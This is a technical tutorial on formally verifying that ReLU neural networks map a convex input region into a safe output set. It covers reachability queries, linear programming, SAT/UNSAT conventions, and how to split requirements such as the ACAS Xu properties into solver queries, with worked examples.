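# Verifying that a neural network maps one convex region into another

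## The question and the terms needed to state it

In neural network verification, a branch of formal methods (the mathematical checking of software and hardware), the goal is to prove that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in a given set. The most common statement is that each of these inputs produces an output in a second set, which contains the outputs the user permits.

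For example, an image classifier might read a handwritten digit and output ten scores, one per digit, with the highest score deciding the label. Suppose it labels a certain image as a 7, and we want to know whether the label stays 7 if every pixel may change by up to 2 percent of the brightness range. The input set contains all the images altered within this limit, and the output set contains every list of scores in which the score for 7 is the highest. Testing can prove that the label changes by finding one altered image with the wrong label, but it cannot prove that the label always stays 7, because there are infinitely many altered images to check.

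The problem became prominent through aviation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Dedicated verifiers of that time could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300 neurons, for instance that they never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) surveyed the methods of the following years, put them into one notation and reimplemented them for comparison. Both works are now out of date on speed. Since 2020, a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers. In *The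 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools, and in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) scheduled a seventh round for July 2026 in Lisbon.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network alternates two operations. The first is an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. The second is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative entry with zero. For an input x and m hidden layers, the whole computation is

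h₀ = x,

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, m,

N(x) = Vhₘ + c.

Each entry of hₖ is the output of one hidden neuron. No ReLU follows the last affine map, so the network can output negative numbers.

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to evaluate by hand:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The hidden weights are 1 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −0.5, and all biases are zero. One can think of the network as a controller, where x is how far a system has drifted from its target and N(x) is the size of the correction. At x = 0.8, the two weighted sums are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU turns them into 0.8 and 0, so the output is 0.8. At x = −0.6, the sums are −0.6 and 0.6, ReLU gives 0 and 0.6, and the output is −0.3. N(x) is x for positive x and 0.5x for negative x, so the outputs over the whole interval run from −0.5 to 1.

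### Neuron phases and linear regions

A neuron is active if its weighted sum is positive, in which case it outputs that sum unchanged, and inactive if the sum is negative, in which case it outputs zero. Authors differ on which name to use when the sum is exactly zero, but the output is zero either way. The neuron's state, active or inactive, is called its phase and is the only source of nonlinearity in the network.

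When the phase of every neuron is fixed, ReLU acts on layer k as multiplication by a diagonal matrix Dₖ, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The first hidden layer becomes D₁(W₁x + b₁), which is affine in x. The second becomes D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂), which is also affine because it is a composition of affine maps, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer, including the output. With the earlier phases fixed, each neuron's weighted sum is affine in x, so the condition that the neuron is active (or inactive) is one linear inequality on the input. The inputs that produce these phases form a linear region, which is therefore the solution set of a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron, and on it the network computes a single affine function.

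*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works this out for a network with two inputs, here called u and v, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer's weighted sums are u, v and −v. When the first two neurons in each layer are active and the third is not, u and v must both be positive, and the first layer outputs u, v and 0. The second layer's weighted sums are then v − u, v and 0, so v must also be greater than u. The output weights are 1, −1 and 1, so wherever v > u > 0, the network computes (v − u) − v = −u.

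The controller has three regions by this definition: x > 0, x < 0, and the single point x = 0, where neither neuron has a positive sum. Many authors would count only two, and Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. Some are based on the neurons' phases and others only on the function, and the resulting counts can differ greatly. If the controller's second output weight were −1, the network would compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which is one straight line, although both neurons would still change phase at zero. The phase-based definition is the useful one for verification because a solver has to handle the network's individual neurons.

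A network with s hidden neurons has at most 2ˢ combinations of phases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so its limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations match no input (in the controller, x and −x are never both positive), but a solver has to find out which.

### Polytopes, boxes and balls

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A simple example is a half-space, the set of all points x with c·x ≤ d for a fixed vector c and number d. A polyhedron is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron. A computer stores a polytope as a list of linear inequalities, Cx ≤ d, with one row per half-space.

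Liu and colleagues also use the word polytope for unbounded intersections. The classifier example requires this broader definition because the score for 7 can increase without limit and still favour the 7, so the set of scores that favour the 7 is unbounded. The distinction between bounded and unbounded sets rarely matters in practice. A ReLU network is continuous, so a closed, bounded input set produces bounded outputs, and restricting the output set to a large enough box doesn't change the answer.

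A box gives each coordinate its own lower and upper limit. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 coordinates, so a box takes 1,568 inequalities. A ball contains all points within a distance ε of a centre, and its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change in any coordinate, and the ball is a box, as in the classifier example. Under the ℓ1 norm, the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ball is also a polytope, which in two dimensions is a diamond. The Euclidean ball is convex but round, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls are popular.

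### Containment and reachability

Let P be the input polytope and Q the safe set, a polyhedron in the output space. The containment question is whether

N(x) ∈ Q for every x ∈ P.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) defines the verification problem this way, with both sets bounded. For the controller, P is the interval [−1, 1]. The answer is yes for Q = [−0.5, 1] and no for Q = [−0.4, 1], because N(−0.9) = −0.45, which is below −0.4.

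Most solvers work on the opposite question. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) defines a reachability query as a network, a list of linear inequalities on the input and another on the output. The answer is yes if some input satisfies the first list and its output satisfies the second. To use such a query for verification, one describes the unsafe outputs and looks for an input that produces one. If Q is the set of y with cᵢ·y ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, k, containment fails exactly when the output for some x in P violates at least one of these inequalities, meaning that cᵢ·N(x) > dᵢ for some i.

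The violation set is the set of input-output pairs that break the property, and the input in any such pair is a counterexample. The property holds when this set is empty. For the controller with Q = [−0.4, 1], the violation set contains the pairs (x, 0.5x) with −1 ≤ x < −0.8.

Some requirements are coupled constraints, which are conditions on an input and its own output together, so they do not fit the form of one input set and one output set. For example, if the controlled system moves from x to 1.5x − N(x), keeping the next state within [−1, 1] is a coupled constraint on x and N(x).

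### Linear programming

Almost every verification method relies on linear programming. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest (or smallest) value of a linear function over all points that satisfy a finite list of linear constraints, which may be inequalities or equations. A solver returns a point where the function attains that value, or reports that no point satisfies the constraints or that the value is unbounded. The simplex method does this by moving from corner to corner of the polytope, and is fast in practice. Other algorithms are guaranteed to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Solvers routinely handle programs with many thousands of variables.

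A linear program cannot express a ReLU directly because the pairs (z, h) with h = max(0, z) form a bent line, which is not convex. The line contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 0.5). Fixing the phases removes the bend, so on a single linear region the containment question becomes a linear program for each inequality of Q. Ferlez and Shoukry build their algorithms on this. For the controller with Q = [−0.4, 1], the program for the lower limit on the region −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 minimises 0.5x. The minimum is −0.5, at x = −1, which is below −0.4, so the property fails. With Q = [−0.5, 1], all four programs (two regions times two limits) give values within Q, which proves the property. This method is difficult to apply to larger networks because of the number of regions.

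### Sound and complete solvers

A solver is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Liu and colleagues call a solver complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. They treat termination after finitely many steps as a separate requirement.

A sound solver can be incomplete. If the controller's output weights are both changed to 1, the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. Its true outputs on [−1, 1] fill [0, 1]. Bounding each neuron separately shows that both lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, and any property proved from them is true, but they cannot establish that the output stays below 1.5. A solver with no other technique has to answer "unknown". It would be wrong to answer "violated"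 because [0, 2] extends outside the safe set.

A complete algorithm is guaranteed to reach an answer eventually, but not within any given time limit. Reluplex is complete, yet on the first ACAS Xu property that Katz and colleagues tested, it finished on 41 networks and ran out of time on four. Its soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, so the proof does not fully cover their implementation, which used floating-point numbers and therefore rounded.

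### Short proofs: NP and coNP

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. Neither definition requires the proof to be easy to find.

For a reachability query, Sälzer and Lange use a list of phases as the proof of "yes", with one bit per neuron. The checker fixes those phases and solves a single linear program. For example, suppose the query is whether the controller can output −0.4 or less. The proof is "first neuron inactive, second neuron active", and the checker looks for an x with −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 and 0.5x ≤ −0.4, such as −0.9. The input x would be an even simpler proof if it could always be written with reasonably few digits, but this isn't obvious because x is a real number. Katz and colleagues did not address this point. Sälzer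 and Lange later showed that whenever a suitable input exists, one of polynomial length exists too.

So reachability is in NP, and the containment question, where a counterexample proves "no", is in coNP. A "yes" to containment is a claim about all the regions at once, and nobody knows a way to prove it that is always short. There is good reason to doubt that one exists, because reachability is NP-complete and verification is coNP-hard (at least as hard as everything in coNP). *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) showed that verification is this hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

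### What SAT and UNSAT mean

Solvers often print SAT (satisfiable) or UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which usually refers to the search for a counterexample. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure, which combines the constraints that encode the network with the negation of the property and passes the result to a solver. UNSAT then means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. Ferlez and Shoukry instead apply the words to the property itself, so SAT means that the property holds.

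| Source | Property holds | Property fails |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | UNSAT | SAT |
| Wu and colleagues | UNSAT | SAT |
| Kaulen and colleagues (competition rules) | unsatisfiable | satisfiable |
| Liu and colleagues | holds | violated |
| Ferlez and Shoukry | SAT | UNSAT |

Confusing the two conventions reverses the meaning of a result. The second ACAS Xu property stated that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex returned SAT for 35 networks and UNSAT for one, so the property failed on 35. A reader who knew only Ferlez and Shoukry's definition would think the property had been proved for those 35.

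## Turning a requirement into a query a solver can answer

An answer to a reachability query must satisfy all of the query's inequalities at once, so a query can describe only convex sets. Many requirements are not in that form. Converting one takes four steps: fix the input set, write down the condition the outputs must satisfy, negate that condition to find the unsafe outputs, and split the unsafe outputs into convex pieces, each of which gives one query.

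The controller takes inputs in [−1, 1], and the requirement is that N(x) is at least −0.4 and at most 1. Negation turns the "and" into an "or", so an output is unsafe if it is below −0.4 or above 1. These unsafe outputs form two separate half-lines, whose union is not convex, but each half-line is convex and becomes its own query. The first query is whether the output can be below −0.4, and the answer is yes, for example at x = −0.9. The second is whether it can be above 1, and the answer is no. The property holds only if both answers are no, so the first answer disproves it.

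### One query for each inequality

The same splitting works for any safe polytope Q with k inequalities, cᵢ·y ≤ dᵢ. The unsafe set is the union of the k half-spaces cᵢ·y > dᵢ, so there are k queries. The half-spaces can overlap, because an output beyond a corner of Q breaks several inequalities at once. Two queries may therefore find the same counterexample, which is harmless. The queries are independent, so a user can run them in parallel and stop as soon as one finds a counterexample.

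In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues split the safe set in this way but pose each query as an optimisation problem, maximising c·N(x) − d over the input set. If the maximum is positive, the property fails, and the maximum is the size of the worst violation. The exact maximum is often too hard to compute, but a proof needs only an upper bound of zero or less for each query.

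For the digit classifier whose label must stay 7, the safe set is defined by nine inequalities, y₇ > yⱼ for each other digit j. An output is unsafe if yⱼ ≥ y₇ for at least one j, which gives nine queries. The query for the digit 1 checks whether the score for 1 can reach the score for 7, and places no constraint on the other eight scores. A yes means that 7 does not have the highest score on its own at some input, but the network may not label that input as a 1, since 9 might score higher. A user who only wants to rule out confusion between 7 and 1 needs only this query. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the full property needs 999 queries.

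### When the unsafe set is already convex

The ACAS Xu networks score five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the lowest score is the best. The property that Katz and colleagues call φ₃ covers an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. Its input set is:

- distance to the intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction to the intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
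- intruder's heading at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own (exactly opposite is π, about 3.14)
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and intruder's speed at least 960.

For all of these inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. At least one of the other four scores (weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right) must be lower. Negation turns each "or" into an "and", so an output is unsafe when the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to all four others. Together, these four inequalities define a convex set, so one query is enough. Katz and colleagues ran it on 42 of the 45 networks and found no counterexample.

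Property φ₅ requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The safe set is convex, but the unsafe set is a union of four half-spaces, so the property takes four queries, one for each half-space.

In general, one can count the queries by writing the requirement in conjunctive normal form, as *SpecRepair* (2021) does for output requirements. This form is a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of inequalities joined by "or". An output violates the requirement when it violates every inequality in at least one clause. Each clause therefore gives one convex piece of the set of violating outputs, so there is one query per clause. The ACAS Xu properties cover most cases in practice.

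| Property | Requirement on the scores | Unsafe outputs | Queries per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | clear of conflict is above 1,500 | 1 |
| φ₃ | clear of conflict is not lowest | clear of conflict is at or below all four others | 1 |
| φ₅ | strong right is lowest | any of the four others is below strong right | 4 |
| φ₆ | clear of conflict is lowest | any of the four others is below clear of conflict | 8 |
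| φ₇ | neither strong turn is lowest | strong left is at or below all others, or strong right is | 2 |
| φ₈ | weak left or clear of conflict is lowest | one of the three others is below both | 3 |

φ₆ takes eight queries because its input set also contains an "or". The intruder may be to the left or to the right but not ahead, which makes two separate boxes, and each box needs four queries.

φ₈ rewards some thought before the splitting. Its unsafe outputs are those where something scores below weak left and something scores below "clear of conflict". There are four candidates for each, so expanding the statement mechanically gives 16 combinations. But if neither of the two permitted advisories is lowest, one of the remaining three must be, and it then scores below both. Three queries cover everything.

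These counts apply to a solver that accepts only inequalities joined by "and". Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to work inside an SMT solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic and can do the splitting itself. The number of queries is a poor predictor of running time. φ₁, the property on which Reluplex timed out for four networks, needs only one query per network.

Requirements of the form "if A, then B" often have a convex unsafe set too. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, give the example of a clothing classifier that must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker" if it labels an image as a coat. The requirement fails only when "coat" has the highest score and "sneaker" scores higher than "pullover". With ten kinds of clothing, this condition is ten inequalities joined by "and", so it is again one query.

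### Which side has to be convex

In all these examples, the pieces of the unsafe set have to be convex, but the shape of the safe set does not matter. This is because the network is affine on each linear region, so it maps the midpoint of two inputs in a region to the midpoint of their outputs. If both inputs are counterexamples, and the input set and the unsafe set are convex, their midpoint is also a counterexample. The counterexamples in the region therefore form a convex set, and finding one is a convex problem, or a linear program if both sets are also polyhedra. Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) use this in *DISCO Verification*, where they list the linear regions that the input set reaches and solve a separate linear problem on each.

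The survey by Liu and colleagues records the same rule as a restriction on tools. Reluplex, Planet, NSVerify and MIPVerify add the unsafe set to their constraints, so that set must be convex, and the safe set they accept is the complement of a polytope. A user whose safe set is itself a polytope must split the problem first. Methods such as ExactReach, which computes the whole set of outputs and compares it with the safe set, accept a polytope directly.

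If the safe set is a ball, the unsafe set is not convex and cannot be split into finitely many convex pieces. Suppose a network's two outputs must stay within a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1.2, 0) and (−1.2, 0) are both unsafe, but their midpoint is the centre of the disc, which is safe. For a polygon, finitely many half-planes cover the unsafe points, one for each side. A circle has no straight sides, and a half-plane outside the disc can touch it at only one point, so no finite number of convex pieces covers exactly the outside.

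Suppose the outputs from one linear region fill a thin rectangle with corners at (−0.9, ±0.1) and (1.1, ±0.1), and a solver looks for the output farthest from the centre. If it starts at (−0.5, 0.05) and moves only in directions that increase the distance, it stops at the upper left corner, at a distance of about 0.91. All nearby outputs are closer to the centre, so the region looks safe. But the right-hand corners are at a distance of about 1.10, outside the disc. Checking all four corners would give the right answer here, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension, so ball-shaped safe sets are hard to verify even on one region.

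A ball-shaped input set does not cause this problem. Suppose the inputs u and v lie in a disc of radius 1, the output on some region is u + v, and outputs of 1.3 or more are unsafe. If two inputs in the disc both give at least 1.3, so does their midpoint, which is also in the disc. If the region covers the upper right part of the disc, the output has a single peak of about 1.41, at u = v ≈ 0.71, and a solver that keeps increasing the output will reach it. The problem is convex but no longer linear, because the disc has a curved edge.

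For a classifier with no hidden layers, Dvijotham and colleagues cite a formula from earlier work for the largest value of yⱼ − y₇ over a Euclidean ball of radius ε. It is the value at the centre plus ε times the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. If y₇ exceeds yⱼ by 2 at the centre and the weight vectors differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, then y₇ stays larger throughout the ball for every ε below 0.4.

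### Replacing a ball with a polytope

A user with a solver for linear constraints can replace a ball with a polytope that either fits inside it or encloses it. A proof for the polytopes also holds for the original balls if the input polytope encloses its ball and the output polytope fits inside its ball. With the opposite choices, a counterexample for the polytopes is also a counterexample for the balls, but a proof may not carry over.

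| Ball | Replacement | If the solver finds no counterexample | If the solver finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set | polytope inside | the original property holds | the output may still be in the ball |
| Safe set | polytope outside | outputs may lie slightly outside the ball | the original property fails |
| Input set | polytope inside | part of the ball remains unchecked | the original property fails |
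| Input set | polytope outside | the original property holds | the input may lie outside the ball |

When a case is uncertain and has a counterexample, we can check whether the counterexample is genuine by measuring one distance. If it isn't, the case remains undecided, because a genuine counterexample may exist elsewhere.

A regular octagon drawn inside the safe disc of radius 1 contains every output within 0.92 of the center, and one drawn around the disc reaches no farther than 1.08 from the center. The rectangle's right-hand corners are 1.10 from the center, outside the larger octagon, so eight queries are enough to prove a violation. With 16-sided polygons, the two distances become 0.98 and 1.02, and the check takes 16 queries.

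Polytopes fit curved regions much less closely in high dimensions. The smallest box around a Euclidean ball of radius ε in n dimensions has corners at a distance of ε√n from the centre, which is 28ε for an image with 784 pixels. A proof for the box also covers the ball, but the box contains images changed far more than the user intended, so verification may fail on the box even when the requirement holds throughout the ball.

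### Choosing the input set

Most tools and test problems use a box as the input set. Liu and colleagues list a box for 14 of the 18 methods in their survey, and boxes were sufficient for 17 of the 19 sets of benchmark problems that Shriver and colleagues collected.

A general polytope is useful when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.1. The possible pairs of readings fill only 19 percent of the unit square, but a box that contains them all has to cover the whole square. A solver given that box could return a counterexample that is a pair of readings that never occurs.

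Polytopes also make it possible to compare two runs of a network. Katz and colleagues define global robustness as the requirement that any two inputs within an ℓ∞ distance δ of each other produce outputs that differ by at most ε. They treat two copies of the network as one network with inputs x₁ and x₂. The distance limit is then a polytope in the joint input space. Each output can differ by more than ε in either direction, so an ACAS Xu network, which has five outputs, needs ten queries. Katz and colleagues could prove the property only for small networks, because the joint network has twice as many neurons and its inputs are not confined to a small region.

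Some methods do not need a convex input set. Dvijotham and colleagues require only that linear functions be easy to maximise over the set. This allows, for example, the set of all images in which at most k pixels change, each by at most ε. To maximise a linear function over these images, one changes only the k pixels with the largest absolute weights.

The user also chooses the size of the set. Katz and colleagues tested whether the advice of one ACAS Xu network stays the same within a distance δ of a given input. At one test point, they found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025. A counterexample within one distance is also within any larger distance, so the user can find the largest safe δ as precisely as they want by repeatedly testing the midpoint between the largest δ proved safe and the smallest δ with a known counterexample.

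### Strict and non-strict inequalities

A safe set c·y ≤ d includes its boundary, so an unsafe output satisfies the strict inequality c·y > d. Linear programs and the basic version of Reluplex use only ≤, ≥ and =, although Katz and colleagues mention extensions of the simplex method that handle strict inequalities.

The difference between "below" and "at or below" matters when an output lands exactly on the boundary. The controller satisfies the property with Q = [−0.5, 1], but if the user replaces "below −0.5" with "at or below −0.5" in the query, the solver returns x = −1, where the output is exactly −0.5 and so still in Q. Finding no input for this relaxed query would have proved the property, but an input that the solver does find can be a false alarm. If the user instead asks for an output of −0.501 or less, any input found is a real counterexample, but finding none proves only that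 the output stays above −0.501. Solving for the minimum output avoids this choice, because the user can compare the result with −0.5 directly. Even then, a solver that rounds its numbers cannot reliably distinguish −0.5 from a value a billionth below it, so it is wise to leave a small margin in the requirement.

In classification, the problem does not arise if ties count as errors. The requirement y₇ > yⱼ is then strict, so its negation, yⱼ ≥ y₇, is in the non-strict form that solvers accept.

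### Reducing several conditions to one output

One can also avoid splitting the unsafe set by adding neurons to the network that compare the outputs. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz show this in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) for the unsafe condition "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃". They add two neurons, t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and a new output z = t₁ + t₂. Neither neuron can be negative, so z > 0 exactly when at least one inequality holds, and the query needs only this one condition.

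For the controller with Q = [−0.4, 1], the new output is

z = ReLU(−0.4 − N(x)) + ReLU(N(x) − 1).

At x = −0.9 the network outputs −0.45, so z = 0.05 and the input is a counterexample. At x = 0.8, z = 0.

Liu and colleagues describe a variant that takes the largest of the differences cᵢ·y − dᵢ instead of adding up their positive parts. At x = 0.8 this gives −0.2, which also shows how far the output is from the nearest limit. ReLU neurons can compute both the maximum, max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, and the minimum, min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The maximum is positive when a or b is positive, and the minimum only when both are, so nesting them can express any combination of "or" and "and". *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) can therefore assume a single output and a condition of the form y > c without losing generality.

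The main benefit is compatibility with more verifiers. MIPVerify, for example, accepts only robustness properties, so it cannot check the coat requirement as written. Shriver and colleagues' tool, DNNV, appends layers that classify each output as a violation or not, which turns the requirement into a robustness property. Of the 223 pairings of a verifier with a set of benchmark problems that could in principle work, they found that 68 worked without DNNV and 166 worked with it. DNNV also simplifies networks and converts files, which accounts for part of the gain. The count does not measure whether the verifiers finish in a reasonable time.

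The "or" is still in the problem, but the added neurons move it into the network, where the solver has to work out their phases along with all the others. The ten-class example needs either nine queries on the original network or one query on a network with nine more ReLU neurons. Elboher and colleagues consider the extra neurons negligible for networks such as ACAS Xu, where φ₅ would add four to the existing 300. But in the controller, the two extra neurons double the size of the network.

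## Adding constraints that tie the output to the input

The queries so far place one set of inequalities on the input and another on the output, so they cannot express a requirement in which the permitted output depends on the input. For instance, a correction of 0.8 from the controller may be right when the system is far from its target and wrong when it is close.

Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRINN*, state a more general problem. It has an input polytope P, an output polytope U, and convex functions h₁, …, hᵣ, each of which takes an input together with its output and returns a number. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies all of

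x ∈ P,

N(x) ∈ U,

hₗ(x, N(x)) ≤ 0 for ℓ = 1, …, r.

Without the functions h, this is an ordinary reachability query. The conditions together describe a violation, so the property holds if no input satisfies all of them. They have to be convex so that, as before, the violations on each linear region form a convex set.

The preprint is inconsistent about which outputs count as unsafe. Equation (1), given above, requires an output inside U, but equation (2), the relaxed program that the tool solves, requires one in the complement of U. The two can give opposite verdicts. If U is [−0.5, 1], which contains every output of the controller, equation (1) has a solution at every input, so the verdict is "unsafe". Equation (2) may have no solution, in which case the verdict is "safe".

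The sensible reading is that U contains the outputs to avoid, and that equation (2) should have U in place of the complement. Khedr and colleagues conclude that the network is safe when the relaxed program has no solution, which is valid only if every solution of equation (1) also solves the relaxed program. A convex solver also could not handle the complement of a polytope directly, because it is not convex. Their robustness example fits this reading too, because the solver looks for altered images that the network assigns to a wrong digit. A user with a safe polytope therefore has to negate it and split the result, as in the previous section. The conditions on h are the same in both equations, so they describe the violation on either reading.

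Their definition also applies a ReLU to the output layer, which would rule out negative outputs, but moving the last affine map into the constraints avoids this restriction. The controller's two hidden neurons then become the outputs a₁ and a₂, and a condition on N(x) becomes a condition on a₁ − 0.5a₂. The experiments are a more serious limitation, because they consist of robustness queries on digit classifiers. These queries have no coupled constraints, so the experiments don't test how well the tool handles such constraints.

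### Requirements that need coupling

Each formula in the table has to hold for every x in P. In the last two rows, x̂ is a second input to the same network.

| Requirement | Formula | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| The next state stays in P | Ax + B·N(x) ∈ P | linear in x and N(x), one query per inequality of P |
| A Lyapunov function V decreases | V(Ax + B·N(x)) < V(x) | usually not convex |
| The output stays below a linear limit | N(x) ≤ a·x + b | linear, one query |
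| The output stays below a curved limit | N(x) ≤ g(x) | convex if g is convex |
| The output rises with input i | N(x) ≤ N(x̂) if x̂ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and the other inputs are equal | linear, on two copies of the network |
| Similar inputs give similar outputs | \|N(x) − N(x̂)\| ≤ δ if no input differs by more than ε | linear, on two copies of the network |

The first row applies to a system whose next state is Ax + B·N(x), where the matrix A describes how the system moves by itself and B describes how it responds to the controller. In the controller example, A is 1.5 and B is −1. If every state in P leads to a state in P, a system that starts in P never leaves it, so checking one step gives a guarantee for all time, provided the model of the system is accurate.

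To check one inequality c·x ≤ d of P, the solver searches for an input with c·(Ax + B·N(x)) > d. On a linear region where N(x) = Gx + g, the left side becomes c·((A + BG)x + Bg), which is affine in x. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that the linear program for the region keeps its constraints and only the function to maximise changes. They ran this check on 160 randomly generated networks, each paired with a random linear system. Every polytope contained a state whose successor lies outside it, so the tool could usually stop early, and the running times are therefore a poor guide to how long a proof would take.

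A system can stay in P without approaching its target. To prove that it approaches the target, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and must decrease at every step. The controller fails this test with V(x) = |x|, because the state −0.6 leads to 1.5·(−0.6) + 0.3 = −0.6 again, so V does not decrease. At the target, V is zero before and after the step, so a solver that looks for a step without a decrease will always find one there. The user therefore has to remove a small box around the target from P. The remaining region is not convex, but it splits into two convex pieces per input.

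A similar condition appears when a network simulates a physical system. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) study a network f that predicts the next state of a damped pendulum from its current state x. Friction removes energy, so the energy of the current state is an upper limit on the energy of the predicted state, E(f(x)) ≤ E(x). For a pendulum of mass m and length l, the energy E is mgh + ½ml²ω², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height and ω is the angular velocity.

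Monotonicity, the fifth row, means that a larger input never gives a smaller output. The solver has to treat both the smaller and the larger input as variables, because the property must hold for every x, and there are infinitely many. Dvijotham and colleagues instead fix one input x, which makes N(x) a constant, and require every larger input to give at least that output. This constrains only the output, but it proves the property for just that x.

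### Carrying the input to the last layer

Many tools accept only conditions on the output. A linear coupled constraint can still be written in that form by copying the input through the network to the last layer.

The copying relies on the fact that ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. If an input x is never below l, then x − l is never negative, and

x = ReLU(x − l) + l.

Since P is bounded, x has a lower bound l on P, which a linear program can find. One extra neuron in the first hidden layer computes ReLU(x − l), and one extra neuron in each later hidden layer copies this value using weight 1 and bias 0. The output layer adds l back and combines the result with the original output.

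The controller has one hidden layer and l = −1, so it needs one extra neuron. The new network outputs the next state directly:

1.5·ReLU(x + 1) − 1.5 − ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

At x = 0.8 this is 2.7 − 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.4, which equals 1.5·0.8 − 0.8. The requirement on the next state is now an ordinary containment question with P = Q = [−1, 1].

Copying the whole input forward adds one neuron per input per hidden layer. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers, so this adds 30 neurons to its 300. The number is much larger for images. The smallest digit classifier that Khedr and colleagues tested has 784 inputs, so copying them would add 1,568 neurons to the 512 in its two hidden layers. However, a constraint of the form a·x + b·N(x) ≤ d uses the input directly only through the single number a·x. Copying just that number forward takes one extra neuron per layer, however many inputs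 there are.

The added neurons are also easier to handle than ordinary ones because they are never inactive, so they create no new combinations of phases for the solver to search. A tool detects this if its lower bound for the neuron's weighted sum is at least zero. Rounding can make a bound of exactly zero slightly negative, so choosing l a little smaller than the true minimum is safer.

Solvers that encode the whole network as constraints don't need the copies. Reluplex, for example, already has a variable for every input and every output, so the user can just add the inequality.

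### Curved constraints

Copying works only for linear coupling, because a ReLU network cannot compute a curve such as x² exactly. Khedr and colleagues' form allows convex curves, but only in the description of the violation.

Suppose a network takes a car's speed v in metres per second and outputs the gap, in metres, to keep from the car ahead. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is v²/10. Suppose also that the network computes N(v) = 4v − 35 on one linear region, for speeds from 10 to 30.

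We could require that the gap never exceed the stopping distance by more than 3 metres. A violation means N(v) > v²/10 + 3, or v²/10 + 3 − N(v) < 0. The left side is a convex function of v and N(v), so the condition fits the form, apart from the strict inequality. The violating speeds form a single interval, from about 15.5 to 24.5, and a convex solver can find one of them.

A more important requirement is that the gap is at least the stopping distance, or v²/10 − N(v) ≤ 0. This function is also convex, but here it describes the requirement. Speeds below 12.9 and above 27.1 violate it, while speeds between them are safe. At 20, for example, the gap is 45 metres and the stopping distance is 40. The violations therefore do not form a convex set, so the query does not fit the form even on a single linear region.

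One way to avoid this is to replace the curve with two straight lines. The line 3v − 20 meets the curve v²/10 at speeds 10 and 20, and the line 5v − 60 meets it at 20 and 30. Between speeds 10 and 30, the higher line lies on or above the curve, by at most 2.5 metres. If the gap is always at least as large as both lines, it is therefore at least the stopping distance. Checking this takes two linear queries. If either query finds an input where the gap is smaller than the line, the user has to check that input against the original curve, as with a polytope that replaces a ball.

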